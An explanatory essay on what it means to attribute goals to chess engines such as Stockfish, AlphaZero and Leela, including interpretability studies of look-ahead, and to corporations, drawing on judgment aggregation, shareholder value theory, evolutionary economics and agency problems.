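AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, and its open-source counterpart Leela Chess Zero have no human rules about what a queen is worth. A neural network takes in the position and outputs a probability for each legal move (the policy) and a prediction of the game's result (the value). A tree search then explores possible continuations, spending more visits on moves that have a high probability or lead to good predicted results, and the engine plays the move with the most visits. The network learns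 from games the engine plays against itself, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes. Training adjusts the value towards the actual result of each game and the policy towards the share of visits that the search gave to each move.

The goal enters this design as a training signal. The rules determine who won each game, and over millions of games those results shape all the learned weights, which are the numbers inside the network that produce its outputs. During a game, the weights mostly guide the choice of moves, though the search still recognises checkmate when it reaches one. Search also makes the engines much stronger. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela had a rating of 2,292 when it played the move with the highest policy output, and 2,858 when it searched through 400 simulated continuations. AlphaZero's rating rose from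 1,777 to 2,470 with search.

The same team also built a player that doesn't search. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend a twentieth of a second on each legal move in every position, estimating the winning chances after it. This produced more than 15 billion estimates and would have taken a single machine 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the estimates. The program plays the legal move with the highest predicted win percentage, without working through the opponent's replies. The largest version reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

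This network was trained to reproduce another engine's estimates of winning chances, not to win, and the difference shows in positions that are completely won. A forced checkmate in three moves and one in five both count as 100%, so nothing in its training favors the quicker one. It also has no record of the plan behind its previous move, so it can keep switching between winning plans until it draws or even loses. As a remedy, Stockfish chose among the network's top five moves whenever all five scored above 99%.

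The network therefore tends to bring about positions with a high win percentage. For most of the game, that is the same as playing to win. Once it has such a position, however, moves that finish the game score no higher than moves that don't, so the researchers had to add that part of the goal from outside the network. They had to do something similar for draws by repetition. The network's input is only the current position, which doesn't show whether the same position has already occurred twice, so separate code sets the value of a repeating move to 50%.

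"It wants to win" is a fair summary of all three designs for an opponent, but it predicts their failures poorly. Stockfish can settle into keeping an advantage that doesn't lead to a win, and the searchless network can fail to finish a game when a beginner would see how to win.

### The queen that comes out early

Winning is written down somewhere in a program like Shannon's, but some things people say an engine wants are not written in it at all. In the 1970s Dennett reported a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because it told an opponent to expect chances to chase the queen around the board. But nothing in the rival program amounted to an instruction to bring the queen out. Dennett used the story to argue against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that having a belief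 or desire means having an internal, sentence-like representation of it.

A program could easily acquire such a habit. Shannon's function awards a tenth of a point for each available move. After each side has advanced its king's pawn two squares, White's queen can move to four squares from its starting square, but from h5 it can move to thirteen. The nine extra moves are worth nearly a pawn, and a search only a couple of moves deep may not reach the point where Black gains time by attacking the queen. The mobility bonus and the short search together produce the habit, though neither contains a rule about bringing the queen out early. Removing the bonus would probably cure the habit, but it would also change how the program plays in many other situations.

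The program's habit of bringing its queen into the open qualifies as a goal in a thin sense, because the program tends to reach that state from many different openings. It is less clear whether the program changes its behaviour in order to reach it. If the opponent blocks the queen's way out, the program won't necessarily look for another, because it chooses moves by their score, and a bishop move may score higher. The habit is better described as a predictable weakness.

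Dennett observes that an opponent who takes the intentional stance toward a chess machine starts with a high opinion of its rationality and lowers that opinion wherever the machine's play reveals flaws. Saying "It wants its queen out" is one of these corrections, because it describes where the program departs from what a player who simply wanted to win would do.

### Looking ahead inside Leela

Nobody can tell how a neural network tends to behave by reading its program, because the program consists mostly of learned numbers. Leela's policy network is strong even without the tree search. It may have learned many patterns, such as "a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually good", which it matches against the current position, or it may have learned to work out what happens next.

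In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the neural network in the chess engine Leela looks ahead. They turned off the engine's search and studied the network alone. The network processes a position in 15 layers and keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. From 900,000 chess puzzles, the researchers kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn has to take it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. If Leela looks ahead, the numbers it keeps for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

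The researchers first replaced the numbers on one square with those from a slightly altered position. They then measured how far this lowered the log odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that Leela would choose the right first move. Replacing the numbers on the square where the follow-up move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. From the other squares, they excluded two that were bound to matter, the one they had altered and the one where the first move lands. The most influential of the remaining 61 in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

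They also found a component that carries information from the landing square of the follow-up back to the landing square of the first move. Setting a single number in this component to zero reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting its other 4,095 numbers to zero together had much less effect.

Finally, they trained a probe, a small program that predicts a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. It identified the square where the follow-up move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights. By itself, the probe shows only that the network contains this information, which it might never use. The swaps and the zeroed number are stronger evidence because they changed the move.

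Jenner and colleagues picked puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so their results don't show how often Leela does it in ordinary positions. They also followed only one line of play per puzzle and didn't test whether Leela compares alternatives. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles in which Leela gave about equal chances to two good lines. Interfering with the follow-up move in one line often made Leela more likely to start the other, as one would expect if it weighs them against each other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to seven half-moves ahead, though they got fainter with distance.

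Cruz adds that this evidence doesn't settle whether Leela is planning or doing a sophisticated kind of pattern matching. That may matter less than it seems for the question of goals, because either way Leela's first move depends on a later move that will happen only if Leela plays the first. By contrast, the bacterium's methyl tags record the last few seconds, and nothing in the cell represents where the next run will lead.

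Sandmann and colleagues later looked at which move Leela's policy network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which a middle layer had the right move and the final layer replaced it with a wrong one, and 23,601 comparable puzzles that Leela solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate. Leela seemed to look ahead normally in the forgotten puzzles even though it ended up choosing the wrong move, and the experiments of Jenner and colleagues gave similar, somewhat weaker results on them.

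The move Leela chose instead was usually quiet and safe. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87% of these puzzles, and in 68% Leela chose a move that neither captured anything nor gave check. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had learned a general preference for safety from ordinary games, where sacrifices mostly fail. To test this, they altered the network's internal numbers so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Its score on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose less, from 88.6% to 92.4%, because the change also made it fail some puzzles it had previously solved. The researchers tested only one network, and they measured "safety" with hand-written terms from an old version of Stockfish, which may not match what Leela learned.

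Leela's policy output is trained to copy the search, not to solve puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether this goal was to blame for the forgotten puzzles by running the search from Leela's training on them. The search put 93% of its visits on the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, the training signal would have favoured the solution, so the fault lies in what the network learned rather than in its training goal.

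In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the value output gives Leela a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy output ranks highest. Whether Leela "really" wanted the winning move therefore depends on which output one looks at. The complete engine mostly removes this conflict, because with enough search it finds the winning move. If anything in Leela deserves the description "wants to win", it is the network and the search together. Someone who examined only the policy network would think Leela somewhat timid.

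### Predicting the result and predicting the move

Assuming that a modern chess engine "wants to win" helps a grandmaster playing against it predict how the game will end much more than it helps them predict the engine's next move.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, says in *Belief in Intelligence* that when he believes Garry Kasparov is the better player, he expects the game to end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won. He can't predict the moves that will lead there. If asked for Kasparov's next move, he could only name the one that looks best to him, and he would name the same one for any lesser grandmaster. He compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend through a strange city. He can't predict each turn, but he knows where they will end up.

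A reader objected, in the discussion of a rerun of *Belief in Intelligence*, that the same is true of tossing coins. Nobody can predict a single toss, yet about half of a large number will come up heads, and a coin isn't trying to do anything. The reader is right that a predictable total doesn't require a goal. But goal-directed behaviour is marked by recovery from disturbance, which coin tosses don't show. If the first 10 of 100 tosses are forced to be tails, the expected number of heads falls from 50 to 45, because the remaining tosses don't make up for it. If a strong engine is forced to play a few bad moves against a weak player, it adjusts its later moves and usually wins anyway.

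The Elo rating system puts a number on how predictable the result is. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. With a lead of 800 points, 10^(−800/400) is 0.01, so E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should score about 99 points. A lead of 200 points gives only 0.76, and players with equal ratings should each score 0.5.

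The formula can mislead when applied to engines, because ratings are comparable only among players who play each other, and engines mostly play engines. The searchless network of Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2,895 on Lichess against people but 2,299 against other programs. Putting both ratings into the formula would wrongly predict that the network could score 97% against itself.

A rating summarises past results, so somebody could apply the formula to forecast a game without any idea of what the players are trying to do. If two equally strong engines meet, knowing that both want to win is almost no help in predicting which one will. A confident forecast needs a large gap in skill as well as a goal. Knowing the goal helps an observer predict how the engine will use its skill. The observer can expect it to give up its queen if that leads to checkmate, and can expect that a trick which worked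 by accident in one game probably won't save the opponent in the next.

The best evidence on how well "it will play the best move" predicts single moves comes from human players. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and two colleagues took roughly 500,000 positions from Lichess games in each of nine skill bands and checked how often an engine's choice matched the player's. They left out the first ten half-moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made in a hurry. No version of Stockfish or Leela matched more than 46% of the moves. For players rated around 1,100, well below average on Lichess, Stockfish matched only about 35%, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022).

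Those figures are far better than guessing, which would be right about one time in thirty, but a forecaster who expects the best move will still be wrong more often than right. Weakening the engine doesn't improve the predictions. When the researchers limited how far ahead Stockfish could search, the stronger versions were better at predicting the moves of almost everyone, including weak players, so a weakened engine evidently makes different mistakes from a weak person.

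Dropping the assumption that people play the best move helped predict their moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's team trained a network called Maia on millions of human games to predict the move a person would play. It doesn't search, and it matched more than 52% of the moves people made. Each of its nine versions was most accurate for players near the level it was trained on. A successor, *Maia-2* (2024), covers all levels with a single model. Maia predicts a player's next move better than Stockfish does because it has learned the habits and common errors of people at that level, which the goal of winning doesn't describe.

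The forecast is somewhat more accurate for engines, but less accurate than one might expect. Ruoss and colleagues found that a small version of their searchless network chose the same move as Stockfish only about 63% of the time, even though it had learned from Stockfish's own estimates. Many of the disagreements probably did little to hurt its chances, since a position often has several good moves. This is part of why results are easier to predict than moves, as a wrongly guessed move would usually have led to the same result.

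Someone who needs to know Stockfish's next move can take the design stance and run a second copy with the same settings and computing time. Attributing a goal to Stockfish is useful to people who can't or don't want to repeat the computation.

### A goal that stops at the edge of the board

Dennett called the rationality of a chess computer "pinched and artificial" because it is a machine for playing chess and nothing else. This narrowness arises because a program first generates the legal moves and then chooses among them. Code outside the searchless network limits it to legal moves. When Ruoss and colleagues let the network choose from all 1,968 move codes instead, its top choice on ordinary positions was legal about 0.5% of the time. Its training had never involved an illegal move, so its scores for them were meaningless.

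The same limit explains why an engine does nothing to stay switched on. Stockfish searches and scores only board positions, and being switched off isn't one, so no move can score higher for making a shutdown less likely. If the operator reaches for the plug when Stockfish is one move from checkmate, its computation doesn't change. Resisting would require a representation of being switched off, an action that could prevent it and a score that made the action worthwhile, and Stockfish has none of these.

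A chess engine does nothing to get a game started. After winning, it sits idle until somebody gives it another position. If its goal were to win as many games as possible, it would make sense for it to look for weak opponents and play all day. Its goal is therefore narrower than "winning at chess" suggests, since it only tries to reach a won position from whatever position it is given, using legal moves.

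The engine keeps pursuing this goal when the position on the board changes, but it doesn't adapt to changes off the board. If one of its rooks is removed, it will find the best way to carry on. If a draw would be enough to win the tournament, it will play as before unless somebody has written code for that case. In an essay quoted in Boing Boing's *Daniel Dennett on chess, Kasparov, and Deep Blue* (2007), Dennett remarked that the best computers played almost indistinguishably from the best people, except that they didn't know when to accept a draw, since they can't be bored, embarrassed or anxious about losing. A programmer can easily add a rule for accepting draws, for example when the score has stayed near zero for twenty moves. But a grandmaster may accept a draw because he is tired or because half a point is enough for the prize money, whereas an engine has no interests outside the game.

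## How can a corporation have a goal that none of its members holds?

Unlike a chess engine, a corporation is made up of people with many interests of their own. If it still pursues profit, or a new factory, something has to turn these separate interests into a common aim. Voting, agreement among the owners, competition from other companies, or a pay scheme can do this, but each can also lead the corporation in a direction that none of its members chose.

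### What makes a decision the corporation's own

In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation has intentions of its own because it has a corporate internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart showing who may decide what and rules, including the corporation's basic policies, for recognising which decisions count as its own. French's example was an oil company whose executives vote on joining a uranium cartel. Suppose one of them votes yes because he took a bribe and another to please a colleague. If the vote follows the company's procedures and fits its policy of raising profits, then on French's account the company joins the cartel to raise profits, even if none of the executives voted for that reason.

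One objection to French's account is that organisation charts often misdescribe how companies work. A founder may settle a decision by phone a week before the board approves it. French's account is compatible with this if it refers to the procedure people actually follow rather than the one on the chart.

A bigger difficulty is that the structure only identifies whose decision it was. A goal also requires behaviour that changes when circumstances do. If the cartel collapses and the company looks for another way to raise the price of uranium, a higher price was probably one of its goals. But the company may have made the decision without having any such goal if nobody there mentions uranium again.

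### Three directors and a factory

When directors disagree, the outcome can depend on how they combine their views. Suppose three directors agree that their company should build a second factory only if demand will keep growing, the company can afford the loan, and its rivals will not build first. Each director doubts a different condition.

| | Will demand grow? | Is the loan affordable? | Will rivals hold back? | Expand? |
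|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | no | yes | yes | no |
| Director B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Director C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the directors vote on the factory itself, they reject it unanimously. If they instead vote on each of the three premises and let the results decide, every premise passes two to one and the company expands, although every director thinks it should not.

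The philosophers List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. Different majorities think that the danger is serious, that the guard would work, and that the loss of pay is bearable, but no employee thinks all three. The problem first came up in law. Two of three judges may find that there was a valid contract, and two may find that the defendant broke its terms, while only one judge believes both and would hold the defendant liable.

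A board often has to give reasons for its decisions, so it may vote on the premises even when everybody agrees about the conclusion. If the minutes record that demand is growing, the loan is affordable and rivals are holding back, shareholders will wonder why the company isn't building a factory.

The premises may also come up at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and the earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide. A company faces much the same constraint if it has promised steady dividends and then signed a large supply contract. Different people may have voted for the dividends and the contract, and perhaps neither group wants the cuts that the two commitments together now require.

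### Why a better voting rule doesn't solve the problem

List and Pettit proved that the trouble extends beyond majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people judging a set of connected propositions that includes P, Q, "P and Q" and the denial of "P and Q". It assumes that each person's judgments are rational in three respects: the person accepts each proposition or its denial (completeness), never accepts both (consistency), and accepts every proposition in the set that follows from the others they accept (deductive closure).

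A voting rule takes everyone's judgments and produces a set of judgments for the group. The theorem places three conditions on it:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of judgments, as long as each person's own judgments are rational in the sense just described.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

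No rule that satisfies all three conditions can guarantee the group a set of judgments that is complete, consistent and deductively closed.

To see why, suppose one of three directors accepts both P and Q, another accepts only P, and the third accepts only Q. P, Q and "not both P and Q" then have two supporters each. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters can matter, so the group has to accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group rejects them, completeness requires it to accept the opposite of each, namely "not P", "not Q" and "P and Q", which is also a contradiction. Requiring a two-thirds majority or a unanimous vote only changes which contradiction the group ends up with.

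Real groups avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions. The directors who vote on premises give up systematicity, because those votes decide about the factory and the directors' opinions of the factory itself are ignored. Systematicity is probably the easiest condition to drop, and List and Pettit call it demanding. A group can instead give up anonymity by letting one person, or a few, decide. List and Pettit think many corporations implicitly do this, because directors have the authority to keep the company's positions consistent whatever the other members think, unless the shareholders revolt. A board can also give up completeness by leaving some questions unanswered.

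Sometimes no such sacrifice is necessary. Suppose an odd number of directors can stand in a row so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side and those who say no are all on the other. The board can then vote on everything without contradicting itself, because the majority will always agree with the director in the middle, whose views are consistent. The three directors with the factory can't form such a row. Each rejects a premise that the other two accept, so whoever stands in the middle has a director saying yes on each side of her.

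### From a judgment to a goal

The theorem is about what a group accepts as true, not what it wants. The three directors may even want the same thing, such as the highest possible profit, and disagree only about the facts.

The factory becomes a goal of the company when the board's decision starts to guide what people do. Managers look for land. If the council refuses permission for one site, they try another, and if steel gets too expensive, they change the design. The company's behaviour now tends towards a finished factory and adjusts to obstacles, so building the factory is one of its goals, even though none of its directors thinks it should be. But it is a subordinate goal, pursued for the sake of profit. The example gives no reason to think that the company's ultimate goal differs from its directors'.

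The company has this goal because its directors vote on premises and its staff carries out what the board decides. If the directors had voted on the factory itself, the company would have done what they all wanted. The theorem doesn't show that such goals are common, or even that this company must have one.

The directors can also get their way by lying. Director A thinks the factory is a mistake, and she may care much more about stopping it than about recording her real view of the loan. If she pretends to think the loan unaffordable, that premise fails by two votes to one and the company doesn't build. This one lie brings the company's plan back into line with what the directors individually want. Moen argues in *Redundant Group Agency* that group members often have an incentive to misrepresent their beliefs in this way, and he takes this as a reason to doubt that treating groups as agents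 helps explain what they do. Directors find it harder to lie usefully when they vote on the premises months apart, because nobody knows in January which later decision the vote will affect.

A closer parallel for goals is the problem of combining preferences, which the economist Kenneth Arrow made famous with an impossibility theorem of his own. Suppose the directors have money to spend on expansion, a dividend or paying off debt:

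- Director A prefers expansion to the dividend, and the dividend to paying off debt.
- Director B prefers the dividend to paying off debt, and paying off debt to expansion.
- Director C prefers paying off debt to expansion, and expansion to the dividend.

A majority of the board prefers expansion to the dividend, a majority prefers the dividend to paying off debt, and a majority prefers paying off debt to expansion. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give expansion a higher number than itself. If the board compares two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the chairman can get whichever option he wants by leaving it until last. Here the votes give the corporation no settled preference, even though each director has a clear one.

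### Why owners with different tastes can agree

Economists have an argument that all of a company's shareholders should want it to be worth as much as possible, although shareholders seem even less likely than directors to want the same thing. A large company may have a million shareholders, including students saving for a house and pensioners who need the income now. The economist Irving Fisher worked out the core of the argument in the early twentieth century.

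Suppose a company can pay an owner 100 now, or invest the money and pay her 121 in a year, with no risk. Everybody can borrow and lend at 10% interest. The later payment is worth 121 / 1.10 = 110 today, so it makes the company more valuable. One would expect impatient owners to choose the 100 anyway. But they do better with the 121, because they can borrow against it:

| What the owner wants | If the company pays 100 now | If the company pays 121 next year |
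|---|---|---|
| To spend everything now | She spends 100 | She borrows 110, spends it, and repays 121 next year |
| To spend everything next year | She lends 100 and gets back 110 | She spends 121 |
| To spend 50 now and the rest next year | She lends the other 50 and gets back 55 | She borrows 50, repays 55 next year, and has 66 left |

Each owner has more to spend at the time she prefers if the company chooses the 121, so the managers don't need to know whether she is patient. They can maximise the company's value and leave her to arrange her own spending. Nobody has to care about market value for its own sake, since the owners all want it as a means to different ends.

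The agreement disappears if owners can't borrow on those terms. If an owner's bank charges 25%, the 121 is worth 121 / 1.25 = 96.8 to her today, and she would rather have the 100 now. An owner who can lend at 10% and doesn't need money until next year still prefers the 121. If the company's shares are publicly traded, the impatient owner can sell hers for about 110 to someone willing to wait, so she needs no loan. A cousin who owns a tenth of a family firm may have no buyer, which is one reason the owners of family firms can argue about dividends for years.

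### Owners who care about more than money

A company's actions may also affect its owners in ways other than the money it pays them. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) gives the example of a General Motors shareholder who buys GM cars and would like them to be cheaper, even if that costs the company some profit. A shareholder who works for GM may prefer higher wages. Owners can also disagree about which risks the company should take when some risks can't be traded in markets.

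Hart and Zingales are mostly concerned with owners who have a conscience. They ask why somebody who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution wouldn't want her company to do the same. In their model, a company chooses between a dirty process and a clean one that earns less. An owner votes for the clean process if

clean profit > dirty profit − λ × damage

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to damage done to other people. The size of her shareholding doesn't matter, because it multiplies both sides equally. If the clean process costs $100 in profit and prevents $120 of damage, she votes for it only if λ is above 100/120, or about 0.83. An owner with a λ of 0.9 will vote for it and one with 0.5 will vote against it. Borrowing and lending can't settle this disagreement, because the owners don't disagree about when they want their money.

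Milton Friedman, the economist best known for defending profit as the purpose of companies, argued that companies should make money within the law and ordinary ethical custom, and that owners who want to do good can use their dividends. Hart and Zingales agree when it comes to charity. If a company's $100 gift does $100 worth of good, an owner would vote for it only if she valued a dollar of good to others more than a dollar of her own (λ above 1), so nobody does. The owners can give the money away themselves, each to a cause she likes.

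Friedman's answer works less well when avoiding damage costs less than undoing it. Hart and Zingales mention Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass shootings. Shareholders who object could spend their dividends on campaigning for gun control, but it might be more efficient for Walmart not to sell the magazines.

In Hart and Zingales's model, a company can also end up more ruthless than its owners, a result they call an amoral drift. Suppose most owners would vote to keep a company clean. A bidder who plans to switch to a dirty process can offer them more than their shares are worth if the company stays clean. A small shareholder knows that her decision to sell almost certainly won't determine whether the bid succeeds, so she doesn't feel responsible for the pollution and takes the money. If the others reason the same way, the company becomes dirty, though most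 of them would have voted against it. The reverse doesn't happen, because someone who bought a dirty company to clean it up would pay the price of a dirty company and then make it less valuable.

This depends on how owners think about responsibility. Hart and Zingales acknowledge that if everyone followed Kant and asked what would happen if all shareholders sold, those who cared enough about the damage would refuse the offer. They find this unrealistic, because people who reasoned this way wouldn't sell an overpriced car or slack off at work either. The model's owners seem fairly lifelike in that they feel no guilt about holding tobacco shares but might vote against selling tobacco to children.

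Most people don't vote their own shares. Households owned 80% of publicly traded shares when Friedman published his argument in 1970. By the time Hart and Zingales wrote, households owned only 27%, and institutions such as pension funds owned 60%. Fund managers often believe they have a duty to vote for whatever makes the most money, so they may push a company towards profit on behalf of savers who would have chosen differently. But Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, describe a dramatic increase in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, including demands that may lower a company's market value.

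Hart and Zingales would like companies to poll their owners on such questions. With more than two options, though, the owners' majority votes can cycle, as the three directors' votes did. Hart and Zingales concede that if shareholders' social preferences differ enough, market value might be the best available goal. In that case the company would pursue market value because its owners couldn't agree on anything else.

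### Survival without intention

Competition might produce companies that look like profit seekers even if nobody in them is seeking profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagines thousands of travellers who drive out of Chicago on roads they choose at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road, and an observer might credit them with foresight. If the petrol stations move to a different road, the traffic will move too, although no driver has changed direction.

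Companies that make losses run out of money, whatever the people in charge were trying to do. The survivors may be skilful or lucky. Alchian borrows an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops as soon as the players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company that has lasted a century could also have survived by luck, and nobody can tell without knowing how many companies started.

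In Alchian's account, a company only has to make some profit to survive, which is a much weaker requirement than making as much as possible. If all the companies in an industry are badly run, the least bad will do well. He also thought that "maximise profit" gives little guidance when the future is uncertain. One project may have a higher average return and another a smaller risk of ruin, and it makes no sense to ask which one maximises profit.

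Friedman (1953) drew the stronger conclusion that natural selection among companies helps to justify the assumption that they maximise profit. He thought the objection that real businessmen don't calculate like that was irrelevant unless the critic had a theory that predicted better. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), evolutionary economists admire Alchian's paper as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of maximisation.

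Later economists studied when Friedman's conclusion follows, and Blume and Easley (2007) review the results in *Market Competition and Selection*. The conclusion follows in a model by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, where prices are fixed, all companies can use the same technology, and companies grow by reinvesting their earnings. The companies that earn the most then grow fastest and take over the market. Blume and Easley found that when prices can change, a company's profitability depends on which other companies are in the market, and inefficient companies can sometimes drive out efficient ones.

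Another problem, which Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found, is that companies that maximise expected profit for their owners are not the ones most likely to survive. Suppose a company keeps a reserve of 10 million and pays out everything above that as dividends. Each year it is equally likely to gain 2 million or lose 1 million. Ten bad years in a row would wipe out the reserve. The chance of that in any particular ten years is 1 in 1,024, but it will eventually happen. A company with the same business that never paid a dividend would add half a million a year to its reserve on average, and it might well last for ever. Selection would favour the second company, even though its owners never receive anything.

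Selection among companies also works less reliably than selection among bacteria. A bacterium that does well passes on its genes when it divides. If a company gets rich by luck, or through a habit that nobody has noticed, other companies have nothing definite to copy. Winter raised this objection against Alchian.

Even where selection works, it doesn't give each company a goal. When the petrol moves to another road, a driver who is looking for petrol changes roads, while Alchian's drivers carry on until they run out. Traffic then survives only on the road with petrol, though no driver has changed roads. An industry may likewise shift towards cheaper methods because companies with expensive methods close, even if no company changes its own methods. Alchian knew that real companies do better than his drivers, and he added imitation and trial and error to his account. A company that copies a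 rival's cheaper method when its own profits fall is changing its behaviour to restore them, so it has a goal of its own.

### Managers with aims of their own

Profit affects a company's behaviour through the decisions of people who usually receive only a small part of that profit. Michael Jensen and William Meckling analysed the consequences in 1976. Suppose a chief executive owns 1% of the shares and would like a company plane, which costs a million a year more than ordinary flights. Her share of the cost is 10,000. If the comfort is worth 50,000 to her, she gains 40,000 from buying the plane, and the other owners lose 990,000. Managers may also buy other companies because running a bigger one brings higher pay and more prestige, or keep an unprofitable division open because they dislike firing people.

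The main worry about letting companies pursue ethical goals is that managers can use them as cover for self-interest, because ethical concerns are hard to measure. Hart and Zingales take this worry seriously. A chief executive who moves the head office closer to her house can always say that she is supporting the local community.

Owners try to correct such behaviour with bonuses, shares for managers and votes on directors. If the company does badly enough, somebody may buy it and replace the management. Hart and Zingales note that hostile takeovers had been rare in the decade before they wrote. Activist investors, who buy a small stake and try to win a vote against the existing directors, had largely replaced them. These measures work like the torpedo's steering, in that a fall in profit sets off changes that tend to raise it again. But the correction can take years, and in the meantime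 the managers may pursue something other than profit.

Pay can also make people serve a goal that none of them cares about. Suppose the buyer gets a bonus for cutting costs, the factory manager gets one for reducing waste, and the sales staff earn commission on each sale's profit. If the price of copper doubles, the buyer will look for substitutes, the factory manager will use less of it, and the sales staff will promote other products. These changes protect the company's profit, although everyone involved may care only about their own pay. If the accounts department stopped reporting costs, the other staff would work just as hard but would no longer adjust in this way. The goal depends on the measurements and the pay scheme, so it can persist after all the current staff have left.

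A badly designed pay scheme gives the company a different goal. If a sales representative earns 5% of revenue instead of a share of profit, she gains 4.50 when she sells a machine for 90, even if it cost 100 to make and the company loses 14.50. When sales fall, she and her colleagues offer bigger discounts. In the short run, the company is pursuing revenue, regardless of its stated goal. If the board notices the losses and changes the scheme, the company is also pursuing profit, through a slower process. As with the bacterium's two feedback loops, we have to specify the process before asking what its goal is.

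### One goal, several or none

In his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha argues that something must have unity of purpose before it makes sense to treat it as an agent. An organism has this unity if its traits evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, its biological fitness. Parts of an organism can undermine it. In some flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria stop the plant from producing pollen. Mitochondria are generally inherited through seeds and not pollen, so this can help those genes spread, but it isn't a goal of the plant. Okasha thinks members' selfish interests undermine unity of purpose in most groups, and that only groups as tightly integrated as a superorganism, such as some insect colonies, qualify as agents.

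Many corporations would fail this standard. Few employees serve their company the way a worker bee serves the hive, and a department that inflates its budget resembles the mitochondria. But the philosopher Robert Wilson, in his review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, objects that unity of purpose is usually a matter of degree. People can have a good deal of inner conflict and still be agents, as when someone buys running shoes and a cake on the same afternoon.

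Wilson's objection is persuasive. Every corporation has internal conflicts, so its unity has to show in how it handles them. Suppose the factory managers want long runs of a single product and the sales staff want variety. If the company usually chooses whichever earns more, and switches when the costs change, the two departments are serving one goal. If the company regularly gives up some profit for safety at a stable rate, one can describe it as having two goals or one goal that combines them. A utility function can represent its choices under either description.

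A corporation has several separate goals if its parts keep pursuing different ends and it has no regular way to settle conflicts between them. For example, the research department protects its long projects, the sales department chases revenue, and which one prevails depends on who attends the meeting. These may still be the corporation's goals and not just personal ones. One way to tell is to see what happens when people leave. If inspections stop when the head of safety retires, safety was his goal, not the company's. But if his successor inherits a budget, inspection rules and a duty to report to the board, the company will probably go on pursuing safety whether or not she cares about it.

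A corporation can also have no overall goal, even though everyone in it is busy. For example, the three directors who keep switching between expansion, dividends and debt run a company that does whatever came last on the agenda. The same company may still have a clear, narrower goal. Its buyers can reliably find the cheapest copper even if its directors never agree on what to do with the money.

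## If the members remain people, what does calling the corporation an agent add?

A corporation's parts are people with goals of their own, so one can fairly ask whether anything remains for the corporation itself to pursue. A buyer who finds her company the cheapest copper may also have children, a seat on the parish council and a pension fund that owns shares in a competitor. At work she can refuse an instruction, tell a regulator that the company is pouring acid into a river, or resign. The CheA molecules in a bacterium and the lines of code in Stockfish can't do any of this.

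### Parts that can refuse

The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, in *The Social Organism* (1860), compared societies with living bodies. Both start small and grow, become more complicated, develop parts that can't live without each other, and outlast those parts. His later *The Principles of Sociology* applies the last point to businesses, describing an old firm that still trades under its founder's name although all its members and employees have changed, perhaps several times. The firm occupies the same place and deals with buyers and sellers as before. A liver also keeps working while its cells die and are replaced.

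Spencer also listed four differences, but he played down three of them. Societies have no fixed shape, but neither do many plants. People live scattered over the land, but some simple creatures consist of cells scattered through a jelly. People can move about, but most go to the same workplace every day. Spencer accepted the fourth difference, that a higher animal feels with one special tissue, while every member of a society feels and the society as a whole does not. He qualified it only by asserting, without support, that labourers feel rather less than educated people. He concluded that a society exists for the benefit of its members and has no welfare of its own to set against theirs.

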